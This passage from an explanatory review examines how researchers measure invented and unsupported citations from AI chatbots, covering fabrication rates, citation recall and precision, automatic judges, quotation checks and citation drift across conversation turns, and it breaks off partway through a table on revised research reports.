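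Naser does not break the counts down this way, so this is only a possibility, but one other result fits it. Of all the distinct titles cited by GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which also gave few citations, 54% were cited by both (a Jaccard similarity of 0.540). For most pairs of models, the figure was between 15% and 25%. Two models that mostly chose from the same lists would overlap heavily, although related models might do so anyway. Naser explains the low counts differently, suggesting that OpenAI may have trained these models to cite only when confident.

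### Answers that drop out

*GhostCite* dropped answers that software could not read, which can also make a model look better. The share of responses in the required format ranged from 48.75% for ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4. The last column below shows each model's real citations as a share of the 28,800 that the prompts requested from it.

| Model | Responses in the right format | Fabrication rate | Real citations per 100 requested |
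|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.67% | 14.23% | 83 |
| GLM-4.5 | 97.22% | 21.25% | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 21.84% | 78 |
| Qwen3-Max | 99.38% | 23.52% | 76 |
| Kimi K2 | 89.09% | 41.86% | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.33% | 45.84% | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 97.90% | 50.92% | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.80% | 59.47% | 38 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 95.06% | 71.90% | 27 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 48.75% | 78.64% | 8 |
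| Grok 4 Fast | 99.03% | 79.98% | 20 |
| Phi-4 | 93.35% | 87.47% | 12 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 62.90% | 94.93% | 3 |

UI-TARS has a slightly lower fabrication rate than Grok 4 Fast, but Grok gave more than twice as many real citations. The two measures also rank Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick in opposite orders. The last column is biased too, because it penalizes a misplaced bracket as much as a list of invented papers, though a reader might not notice the bracket. Dropping unreadable answers can also distort the fabrication rate. If a model breaks the format mostly on unfamiliar topics, where its citations are worst, the rate will be too low.

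### Why models guess

The prompts in both studies encouraged guessing. *GhostCite* required an exact number of references and did not allow an empty list. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed but also to list at least eight, so a model confident about only five would have to break one of the instructions.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of language models create similar pressure. They first explain how errors arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors.

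The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the habit. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always at least as good. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favoring models that guess.

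Chatbots often get references wrong, although the rule about facts that appear only once would predict few such errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a publication usually appears in many places, such as its author's website and other papers' reference lists. They tentatively suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

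The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. The question gives a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. By the same rule, the break-even penalty of 0.34 for Scout and GPT-5-mini corresponds to a threshold of about 26%. Under the strict cut-off, Scout is therefore the better choice only for users who would accept a citation with roughly a one-in-four chance of being real.

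In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on 4,326 short factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce errors, they had each model answer every question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this lowered every model's score, and GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the same method raised every model's score, and GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

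Stating the penalty also helped without the double-checking. GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the researchers applied the penalty without mentioning it, and 0.18 when the question mentioned it. But the models did not adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double-checking, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users seldom state a threshold, and that the rule does not cover hedged answers such as "I would guess".

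Later papers mostly extend the argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies it to reward models, which grade answers during training, and to language models that act as judges. Both can favor confident, detailed answers over accurate ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites DeVilling's similar argument that training on human preferences rewards fluent claims whether or not the model has good grounds for them. If these arguments are right, new scoring rules for benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

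Researchers have also studied whether training can teach models to abstain. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that avoiding hallucination is a separate ability from accuracy. A model with 4 billion parameters could match much larger ones in how well its stated confidence tracked its performance. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues, however, that training with a fixed penalty gives a model a single attitude to risk, whatever the user needs. It also reports that an earlier attempt to train models on stated thresholds failed to make their behavior vary with the threshold, and proposes a training method to fix this.

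A model can lower its fabrication rate by citing only the safest works, because abstentions don't count against it. Measuring accuracy instead rewards guessing, since an abstention counts as an error. A penalized score avoids both problems, but someone has to choose the penalty, and the right one for a legal brief is unlikely to suit a casual reading list.

### When models abstain

Whether a model abstains also depends on what it is asked about. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) mainly study longer conversations in *HALLUHARD*, but they also asked models 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and research papers the team had invented. Others, with the same wording, were about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure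 ones.

Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented paper leaves no trace in the training text, while an obscure one leaves a faint trace. That trace gives the model some chance of guessing correctly, and scoring based only on accuracy encourages it to guess in such cases. This is a hypothesis, since the experiment did not examine the training data. Invented papers are convenient for testing because the correct response is always to say that the paper cannot be found. But whatever the explanation, a test that used only invented papers would make chatbots look more cautious than they are with obscure real ones.

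More reasoning before answering had no consistent effect. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often than the standard version, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

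## Checking whether the source supports the claim

A citation can match a real work in every detail and still not support the claim it follows. To detect this, a judge has to read the source and compare it with the answer, so a database search is not enough. The two standard metrics, citation recall and citation precision, date from 2023. Studies now apply them under such different rules that the same answer can get very different scores.

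### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined citation recall and citation precision in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statements. An answer that cited the entire web after every sentence would have high recall but precision close to zero.

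Suppose a chatbot answers the question about night shifts and memory in five sentences with six citations.

| Statement | Citations and their support | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses recall fewer words after a night shift. | Okafor and Lind (full) | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Rotating shifts slow recall. | Brandt (full), Okafor and Lind (none) | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Shift work impairs memory in nurses and factory workers. | Okafor and Lind (nurses only), Brandt (factory workers only) | Yes | 2 of 2 |
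| Naps restore memory. | Okafor and Lind (none) | No | 0 of 1 |
| The effect fades within a week. | None | No | – |

Recall is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 and precision is 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67. Liu and colleagues also combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is about 0.63 here. Neither paper cited for the third statement fully supports it, but the two together do, so both citations count. A citation that gives only partial support does not count if the statement still lacks full support, or if another citation fully supports the statement alone.

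In a study by Liu and colleagues, 34 annotators judged the answers of four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, to 1,450 questions. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Precision tended to be lower where annotators found the answers more helpful (a correlation of −0.96). The researchers suspect that some engines copied closely from web pages, which keeps citations accurate but can make an answer less relevant to the question.

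Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated both metrics in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, which introduced the ALCE benchmark. ALCE replaces the annotators with an entailment model, a language model trained to detect whether one text implies another. A statement scores 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, imply it. A citation scores 1 for precision if its statement scores 1 for recall and the citation either supports the statement alone or is needed for the other citations to support it. These rules also give 0.60 and 0.67 in the example. Schreieder and colleagues found nine later studies that reused the benchmark.

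One ALCE experiment tested the effect of adding citations after the model has written its answer. On one dataset, GPT-3.5's answers contained 40.4% of the expected facts when the model was given passages first, and 38.3% when it answered without them and the system then attached the closest passage to each statement. Citation recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, fell much further, from 73.6% to 26.7%.

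A system can get high citation scores without giving a useful answer. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get nearly perfect citation scores by returning the top search result as its answer and citing it, which is why ALCE also measures fluency and correctness.

Later studies use the same metric names but sometimes change the definitions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, counts a citation towards precision if it supports some key points of the statement, even if nothing supports the rest. This rule will usually produce a higher precision score than the 2023 rules.

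### Why a working link proves little

A working, relevant link doesn't show that a claim came from the linked page. Search engines return pages on roughly the right topic, so a model that copies addresses from its search results will nearly always give such links. The model may still have written the claim from memory, taken it from a different page, or merged details from several pages.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference. The researchers had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on research questions, then checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts. A language model judged the last two. The table shows results for six of the models.

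| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Of the 11 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini had the highest link scores but were among the three weakest on support. Across the 11, the Spearman correlation between the first and last columns is about zero. Link scores range only from 94% to 100%, which makes a correlation hard to detect but also means that checking links barely distinguishes these models.

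The support scores look low partly because of the scoring rules. Onweller and colleagues judge each claim against one source at a time, so two sources that support a claim only in combination would probably both fail. In the night-shift example, that would lower the score from 67% to 33%, or two supporting citations out of six. They also apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover.

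When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (such as searches) from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Link and relevance scores stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the decline in support to information overload, because the model has more passages to mix up.

### Where the support gets lost

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced these failures inside three open deep research systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* Such a system divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own job. Searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences only with what that agent had received, so that it did not take the blame for earlier mistakes. They sorted the errors into four types:

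- The agent's input does not support the sentence (a hallucination).
- The input supports the sentence, but only through material that had no citation.
- The input had citations, but the agent dropped them all.
- The agent kept some citations, but not enough to cover the sentence.

Agents that summarized one document at a time had the lowest error rates, from 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. An agent in Nvidia's AI-Q that summarized all the results of a search together made errors in 62.0%. This fits the idea that models mix up sources when they combine them, although the agents also ran on different models.

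In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, and only about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the orchestrator had the information but failed to cite it properly. A report can therefore score low on recall even if its claims are mostly based on what the system read. Readers still can't verify those claims, but the remedy is to keep better track of sources. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and gave it raw snippets instead of the researchers' notes. These changes raised recall by 5 points and precision by 3 to 7.

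### Reading the full source

A judge given only search snippets can miss evidence deep inside a paper. The main part of *HALLUHARD*, by Fan and colleagues, therefore uses full texts. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every message includes an instruction to give inline citations for factual claims.

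For the three text domains, checking works as follows:

1. A language model extracts individual claims with their citations, skipping statements that have none.
2. Another model searches for the cited work in up to five rounds, and the software fetches web pages and PDFs.
3. The software keeps the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini gives one verdict on whether the reference is real and correct, and another on whether the source fully supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that can run its own searches takes over.

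A claim counts as hallucinated if either verdict is negative. One chatbot, for example, cited the real paper behind SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper actually requires answers that do not change over time, so the reference passed and the content failed. The score is

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims ÷ claims that the judge could extract and verify

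The first step drops uncited statements, so this rate is closer to one minus precision than to one minus recall. For programming questions, a single invented package or function makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. The benchmark's overall average therefore mixes rates measured per claim with rates measured per answer.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each text domain and sampled five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per domain (100 conversations × 3 answers × 5 claims). They argue that a fixed sample also keeps the comparison fair when some models make fewer claims than others. Sampling stops long answers from dominating the score, but a model that makes only a few safe claims would still look better than one that attempts a fuller answer.

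Averaged over all four domains, web search reduced the hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Newer models have since replaced both.

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Either fails | Reference passes, content fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |
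| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |

The first two columns overlap almost entirely because the judge is instructed to fail the content whenever the reference fails. The last column is the share of claims with a sound reference but unsupported content, calculated by subtracting the first column from the third. Search barely changed that share for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but it gave the model many more sound references, so the failure rate among claims with a sound reference fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus 4.5, that rate fell much further, from 74% to 24%.

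That difference may reflect the kinds of sources cited rather than more careful reading by Opus. Fan and colleagues note that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models could not open from their search results. A chatbot can therefore improve its score by citing an encyclopedia instead of the original research, even though some users would consider that a worse answer.

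### How far to trust the judge

Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took each student around ten hours. The students agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. The automatic judge matched their consensus 87.9% of the time on content and 97.0% of the time on references. In a second check, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims and agreed with 86% of those on content. This check is easier for the judge to pass, because someone reviewing a decision may defer to it instead of reaching their own.

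The 87.9% is based on 120 claims and has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the judge may be as reliable as a second person or clearly worse. Many of the disagreements are about how strict to be. In one case, a chatbot cited a psychology book for the advice to guide struggling learners with questions, and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge failed the claim because the samples were not in the book, but the student annotators accepted it.

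Judge errors can make the gap between two models look smaller or create a gap where none exists. Suppose the judge catches 88% of unsupported claims and wrongly fails 12% of supported ones. Two models with true failure rates of 30% and 35% would score 34.8% and 38.6%, which narrows the gap from 5 points to 3.8 but preserves the ranking. The judge may also wrongly fail one model's supported claims more often, perhaps because that model paraphrases more freely. If both true rates were 30% and the judge wrongly failed 12% of one model's supported claims and 16% of the other's, their scores would differ by 2.8 points.

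Sampling adds more noise. GLM-4.7 scored 67.7%, 64.6% and 69.4% on legal cases at three temperatures, with no trend. Differences of a few points on *HALLUHARD* are therefore weak evidence that one model is better, and the 0.6-point gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 is no evidence at all. The 23-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking on research questions with search is stronger evidence, because the judge's errors could produce it alone only if nearly all of them favored Opus and counted against GPT.

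Judging gets harder with more categories. Hirsch and colleagues' judge assigned one of six labels to each of 50 sentences and matched people's final labels on 76% of them. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two people. Totals for each type of error are therefore less reliable than the overall error rate.

### Checking quotations

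Requiring the chatbot to quote its source makes part of the job mechanical. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable by Construction*, published in September. They gave 14 models 222 synthetic clinical questions along with relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model had to follow every claim with a short quotation copied exactly from a section. Four measures track what happens to the claims:

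- Citation coverage is the share of claims with a citation.
- Verbatim compliance is the share of quotations that appear in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and ellipses.
- Claim support is the share of claims with a genuine quotation that the quotation fully supports. A lenient version also accepts partial support.
- The certified claim rate is the share of all claims that have a genuine quotation and full support from it.

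The table shows how many claims remained after each stage for six models.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a genuine quotation | Certified | Certified or recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
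| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Ordinary software can check whether a quotation is genuine by searching for it in the source, so this step doesn't need a language model. The judge and any doctor who wants to verify the answer then have to read only a sentence or two instead of a paper. On 70 claims, the judge agreed with one human annotator 91.4% of the time and with another 88.6% of the time, though both annotators co-wrote the study.

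A genuine quotation can still fail to support the whole claim. For example, Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent preeclampsia, but its quotation didn't mention when to start. Most of the unsupported parts were extra details like this one, and outright contradictions were very rare. The last column of the table also counts partly supported claims if a language model found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections provided. Including these raises Opus 5's figure from 37.1% to 85.1%, so most of its uncertified claims had a basis in the guidelines but inadequate quotations.

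The instructions caused some of that inadequacy by asking for a short quotation. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a quotation that supports every point of the claim, Opus 5's certified rate rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%. Long sentences also put a model at a disadvantage, because the judge assesses whole sentences and fails any sentence with an unsupported detail. Opus 5 writes long sentences, but it trailed GPT-5.4 even on claims of under 25 words, where 59.3% of its claims were fully supported, compared with 81.0% of GPT-5.4's.

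The study also shows that coverage depends heavily on how citations are matched to claims. GPT-4.1 mini often put all its citations at the end of the answer. Its coverage was 49.6% when a citation applied only to the nearest claim, but 86.3% when it could apply to the five claims before it.

The choice of judge also affected how some models compared. The main judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found full support for 73.8% of the quoted claims from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 73.5% of those from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Grok 4.3, judging the same answers, found full support for 62.6% and 53.6%, which widened the gap between the two models from 0.3 to 9 percentage points.

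Quotation checking can also miss a lack of context. Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8% of the verbatim snippets in AI-Q and 6.4% of those in another system, MS-Agent, lost essential context when an agent cut them out of the page. A judge that is given only the quotation cannot detect this. A claim can also be false even when a genuine quotation fully supports it, because the guideline itself may be out of date.

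### How assistants source the news

News organizations have run tests in which journalists judge whole answers. The largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs.

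*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy errors affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The Sofia Globe's *Study: AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time* reports that this was more than double the rate of any other assistant, and that results had improved somewhat since a BBC test earlier in 2025.

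In the EBU and BBC study, sourcing problems include missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, which covers more than recall and precision do. The accompanying toolkit also lists wrong credit for syndicated stories. If an assistant credits a story to the wrong newspaper, the citation is misleading even if the linked page supports every word.

The 31% is a share of answers, so it isn't comparable with *HALLUHARD*'s share of claims. If every answer made eight claims, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious sourcing problem, about 34% of answers would have at least one. The figures are also more than a year old. The EBU wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the results from October 2025.

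## How citations change during a conversation

The metrics in the previous sections score each citation or answer separately, so they can't detect when a chatbot cites a paper in its first reply but drops it by the third, or keeps an invented reference in every rewrite. Seetha Ram proposed metrics for these patterns in *Citation Drift* (December 2025). Some of the paper's reported results contradict its own formulas, so the metrics are more useful than the results.

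### Five turns with four Llama models

Seetha Ram tested four of Meta's Llama models on 12 synthetic paragraphs about well-known research. The dataset covered 36 real papers, six from each of six fields. They included BERT and GPT-3 in language processing, AlphaFold in medicine and Fitts' law in human–computer interaction. Every conversation followed the same script:

1. Summarize the paragraph and list its central references.
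2. Explain how each cited work supports the claims.
3. Rewrite the text for graduate students.
4. Explain it for a 12-year-old.
5. Add three related papers and integrate them.

At each turn, the prompt also asked for references in a fixed format, with title, authors, year, venue and DOI. The temperature was zero, and the models could see the whole conversation so far. Software then extracted the citations from each reply.

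The paper reports analyzing "240 conversations", but 4 models × 12 paragraphs × 5 turns makes 240 turns, which is 48 conversations, or 12 per model. Each conversation has four pairs of consecutive turns, so each model's stability score depends on at most 48 comparisons.

### The five metrics

Suppose A, B and C are real papers, and X and Y are invented. A chatbot cites A, B, C and X at turn 1, then A, B, X and Y at turn 2.

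| Metric | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Turn stability | Works cited in both turns ÷ distinct works across the two turns | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 |
| Drift rate | Works cited in only one of the two turns ÷ distinct works across the two turns | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 |
| Fabrication rate | Invented or incorrect citations ÷ all citations | 1 ÷ 4 = 25%, then 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |
| Drift entropy | −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of each kind of change | Depends on the list of kinds |
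| Willingness to cite | 1 if the turn has any citation, otherwise 0 | 1, then 1 |

Turn stability is the Jaccard similarity between the sets of works cited in two turns. Keeping a citation to a nonexistent work raises the score as much as keeping a citation to a real one.

A chatbot that repeats the same invented works at every turn therefore has a stability of 1 and a fabrication rate of 100%, while one that cites entirely different real works each time has a stability of 0 and a fabrication rate of 0%. The second chatbot would annoy anyone trying to keep a consistent reference list, but it is more useful than the first because the works it cites exist.

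### Results that don't add up

The table shows Seetha Ram's averages for each model, with one added column for the sum of stability and drift rate.

| Model | Turn stability | Drift rate | Sum | Fabrication rate | Drift entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.481 | 0.197 | 0.678 | 37.7% | 1.114 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.161 | 29.3% | 0.385 |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 0.000 | 0.239 | 0.239 | 76.2% | 0.807 |
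| Llama 4 Scout | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.232 | 85.6% | 1.005 |

Stability and drift rate should add up to 1 in every row of the table, because each distinct work appears either in both turns or in only one. Averaging over many pairs of turns doesn't change that. Seetha Ram acknowledges this in an appendix but keeps both metrics because they emphasize different aspects. In the table, however, Maverick has the highest stability, so it should also have the lowest drift rate, but Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest.

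One possible explanation is that the software recognized no citations in many turns. If two consecutive turns are empty, each formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, which a program might record as zero. The sum would then be the share of turn pairs with at least one recognized citation, or 68% for Maverick and between 16% and 24% for the others. Leaving out the empty pairs would raise stability to about 0.71 for Maverick and 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B, reducing Maverick's lead from a factor of eight to a factor of two.

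This is only an inference, and it can't fully explain the sums. With 48 pairs per model, each sum should be a whole number divided by 48. Llama 3.3 70B's 0.161 corresponds to 7.7 pairs, and none of the other sums corresponds to a whole number of pairs either, even allowing for rounding. Perhaps some turns are also missing from the averages.

Seetha Ram's abstract describes the evaluation tools as reproducible, but the paper does not link to any code that could settle the question. The ACL Anthology, which hosts the paper, lists no correction. The same author's follow-up, *When AI Cannot Reproduce Itself* (Ram, 2026), reprints the table unchanged.

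The two stability scores of 0.000 are also suspicious. They imply that in 12 conversations, almost no citation from Scout or Llama 3.3 8B was repeated in the next turn. Yet these models could see their earlier answers, and the second prompt told them to explain the works they had just cited. The software may have failed to recognize repeated citations. It accepted several formats, including DOIs, web links and author–year mentions, and the paper doesn't explain how it matched one format with another. If a model gave BERT's DOI at one turn and wrote "Devlin et al. (2019)" at the next, a simple comparison would count them as two different works. Seetha Ram's definition of drift includes changes of format, so the scores may partly reflect formatting.

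Some smaller claims also conflict with the table. The text says Maverick is eight times as stable as Llama 3.3 8B, which is impossible because that model scored zero. The ratio fits Llama 3.3 70B instead. The abstract says Maverick has the lowest "fabrication entropy", a metric the paper never defines, but in the table it has the highest drift entropy.

Even if all the figures were right, they would not identify a single best model, because Maverick is the most stable but Llama 3.3 70B fabricates least. Seetha Ram recommends Maverick for work with citations, which makes sense only if consistency is worth an extra eight percentage points of fabrication. That difference could also be due to chance, since there are only 12 conversations per model. The table has no standard deviations, although the appendix says the paper reports them.

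### A script that requires change

Turn stability also penalizes a model for following this script's last prompt, which is a request for three new papers. Suppose a faultless model cites the same three papers in the first four turns, then keeps them and adds three real ones. Its stability is 1 for each of the first three pairs of turns but 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 for the last, which gives an average of 0.875. A model that ignored the request and repeated its old list would score 1.

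The fabrication rate may penalize the same model. Seetha Ram describes the accuracy check as "gold-standard DOI verification" and lists live DOI checks as future work, which suggests that the verifier checked citations only against the 36 papers in the dataset. If so, it would have counted any other real paper as fabricated, including the ones requested in the last prompt. Three of the faultless model's 18 citations would then be wrongly flagged, giving it a fabrication rate of 17%.

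The follow-up paper defines drift more narrowly, as change in response to "semantically equivalent prompts". The script's prompts aren't equivalent, since explaining a paragraph to a 12-year-old is a different task from finding three more papers. Ram also interprets drift at temperature zero as a failure of reproducibility, but the experiment compares turns within one conversation, not repeated runs of it. A chatbot could cite different works at every turn, and so have a turn stability of zero, yet produce the same sequence of citations whenever someone reran the script.

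### Drift entropy

Entropy measures how mixed a set of categories is. It is zero when everything belongs to one category, 1 bit for two equally common categories and 2 bits for four. Seetha Ram applies it to the kinds of citation change to measure how predictable the changes are.

A low entropy score can be very good or very bad. Entropy is zero both when a chatbot keeps every citation at every turn and when it loses every citation, because in each case the same thing happens to all the citations.

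The score also depends on which kinds of change one counts, and the paper never lists them. In the example with A, B, C, X and Y, three works stay, one disappears and one is new. There are at least three reasonable ways to count this:

| Kinds of change | Shares | Drift entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Kept or changed | 3/5, 2/5 | 0.97 bits |
| Lost or added, ignoring works that stay | 1/2, 1/2 | 1.00 bit |
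| Kept, lost or added | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1.37 bits |

Maverick's score of 1.114 bits means that Seetha Ram used at least three kinds of drift, because two kinds can't give more than 1 bit. The paper's introduction mentions mutation, loss and fabrication as forms of drift. If those were the three kinds, there was no category for a real paper that the model added because the user asked for it. Without the list of kinds, nobody can compute a comparable score for another chatbot.

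### Errors that carry over

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan and colleagues tested models in three-turn conversations. Hallucination rates rose at later turns on law, medicine and research questions, where the models had to cite sources, but fell on programming questions.

Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. A model rereads the whole conversation before each new reply, including any wrong references from turn 1. The researchers counted how many of the wrong references in seven models' first answers to research questions reappeared later in the conversation.

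| Model | Wrong references at turn 1 | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Across all seven models, 137 of 1,860 wrong references (about 7%) reappeared. Direct repetition therefore seems too rare to explain most of the errors at later turns. If the count covers only the claims that the researchers sampled for judging, it will have missed some repeats. Earlier errors could also lead to new ones without reappearing, for instance if a model that has just cited loosely is more likely to keep doing so.

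The questions may explain part of the rise. The opening questions are fairly general, such as how survival analysis handles incomplete observations. For legal conversations, the model that wrote the follow-ups had instructions to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles. Narrower legal questions probably call for more obscure cases, which models get wrong more often. Fan and colleagues explain the opposite trend in programming similarly. Those conversations tend to start with a request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to invent code.

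Correcting the wrong references in the conversation before asking the follow-up question would be one way to separate the two explanations. If the error rate at turn 2 then fell, the earlier mistakes would be at least partly responsible. If it stayed the same, the harder question would be the more likely cause.

The automatic follow-ups also make it harder to compare models. Each follow-up is based on what the model has just written, as a real user's would be, so two models that start with the same question soon get different ones. Seetha Ram's fixed script avoids this problem, but its questions stay the same even after a strange or incomplete answer.

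Repeated errors can also make high turn stability a fault. The chatbot that cited A, B, C and the invented X at turn 1 would have a stability of 1 if it repeated all four at turn 2. If it dropped X and cited only A, B and C, its fabrication rate would fall from 25% to zero, but its stability would be only 0.75.

A better approach is to calculate separately the share of real works and the share of invented works that the chatbot keeps. In the original example, it kept two of three real papers (67%) and the only invented one (100%). Ideally, it would keep all the real works (100%) and none of the invented ones (0%), at least while the user wants the same references. This approach requires a verifier, which can make errors, whereas turn stability needs only the two lists.

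The last column of the table shows the second of these shares, which can mislead if read alone. DeepSeek Reasoner has the lowest share partly because it started with by far the most wrong references. It repeated 16 of them, as many as GPT-5 did. A model that replaced every wrong reference with a new wrong one would score 0%.

### Revising research reports

Two studies from 2026 follow citations through several drafts of a research report. Both use deep research agents, so they test a more realistic task than recalling famous papers.

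In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write reports and then revise them in response to one of three kinds of feedback. The first was only an instruction to reflect on the report and revise it. The second was a request to add something missing or correct something wrong, and the third was a request to change the format, such as to bullet points or a short summary. The researchers then measured citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that their sources support.

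The table shows the results for four agents, as simple averages over three sets of questions. Changes are in percentage points.

| Agent | Faithfulness of first report | Change after "reflect and revise" | Change after content request | Change after format request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
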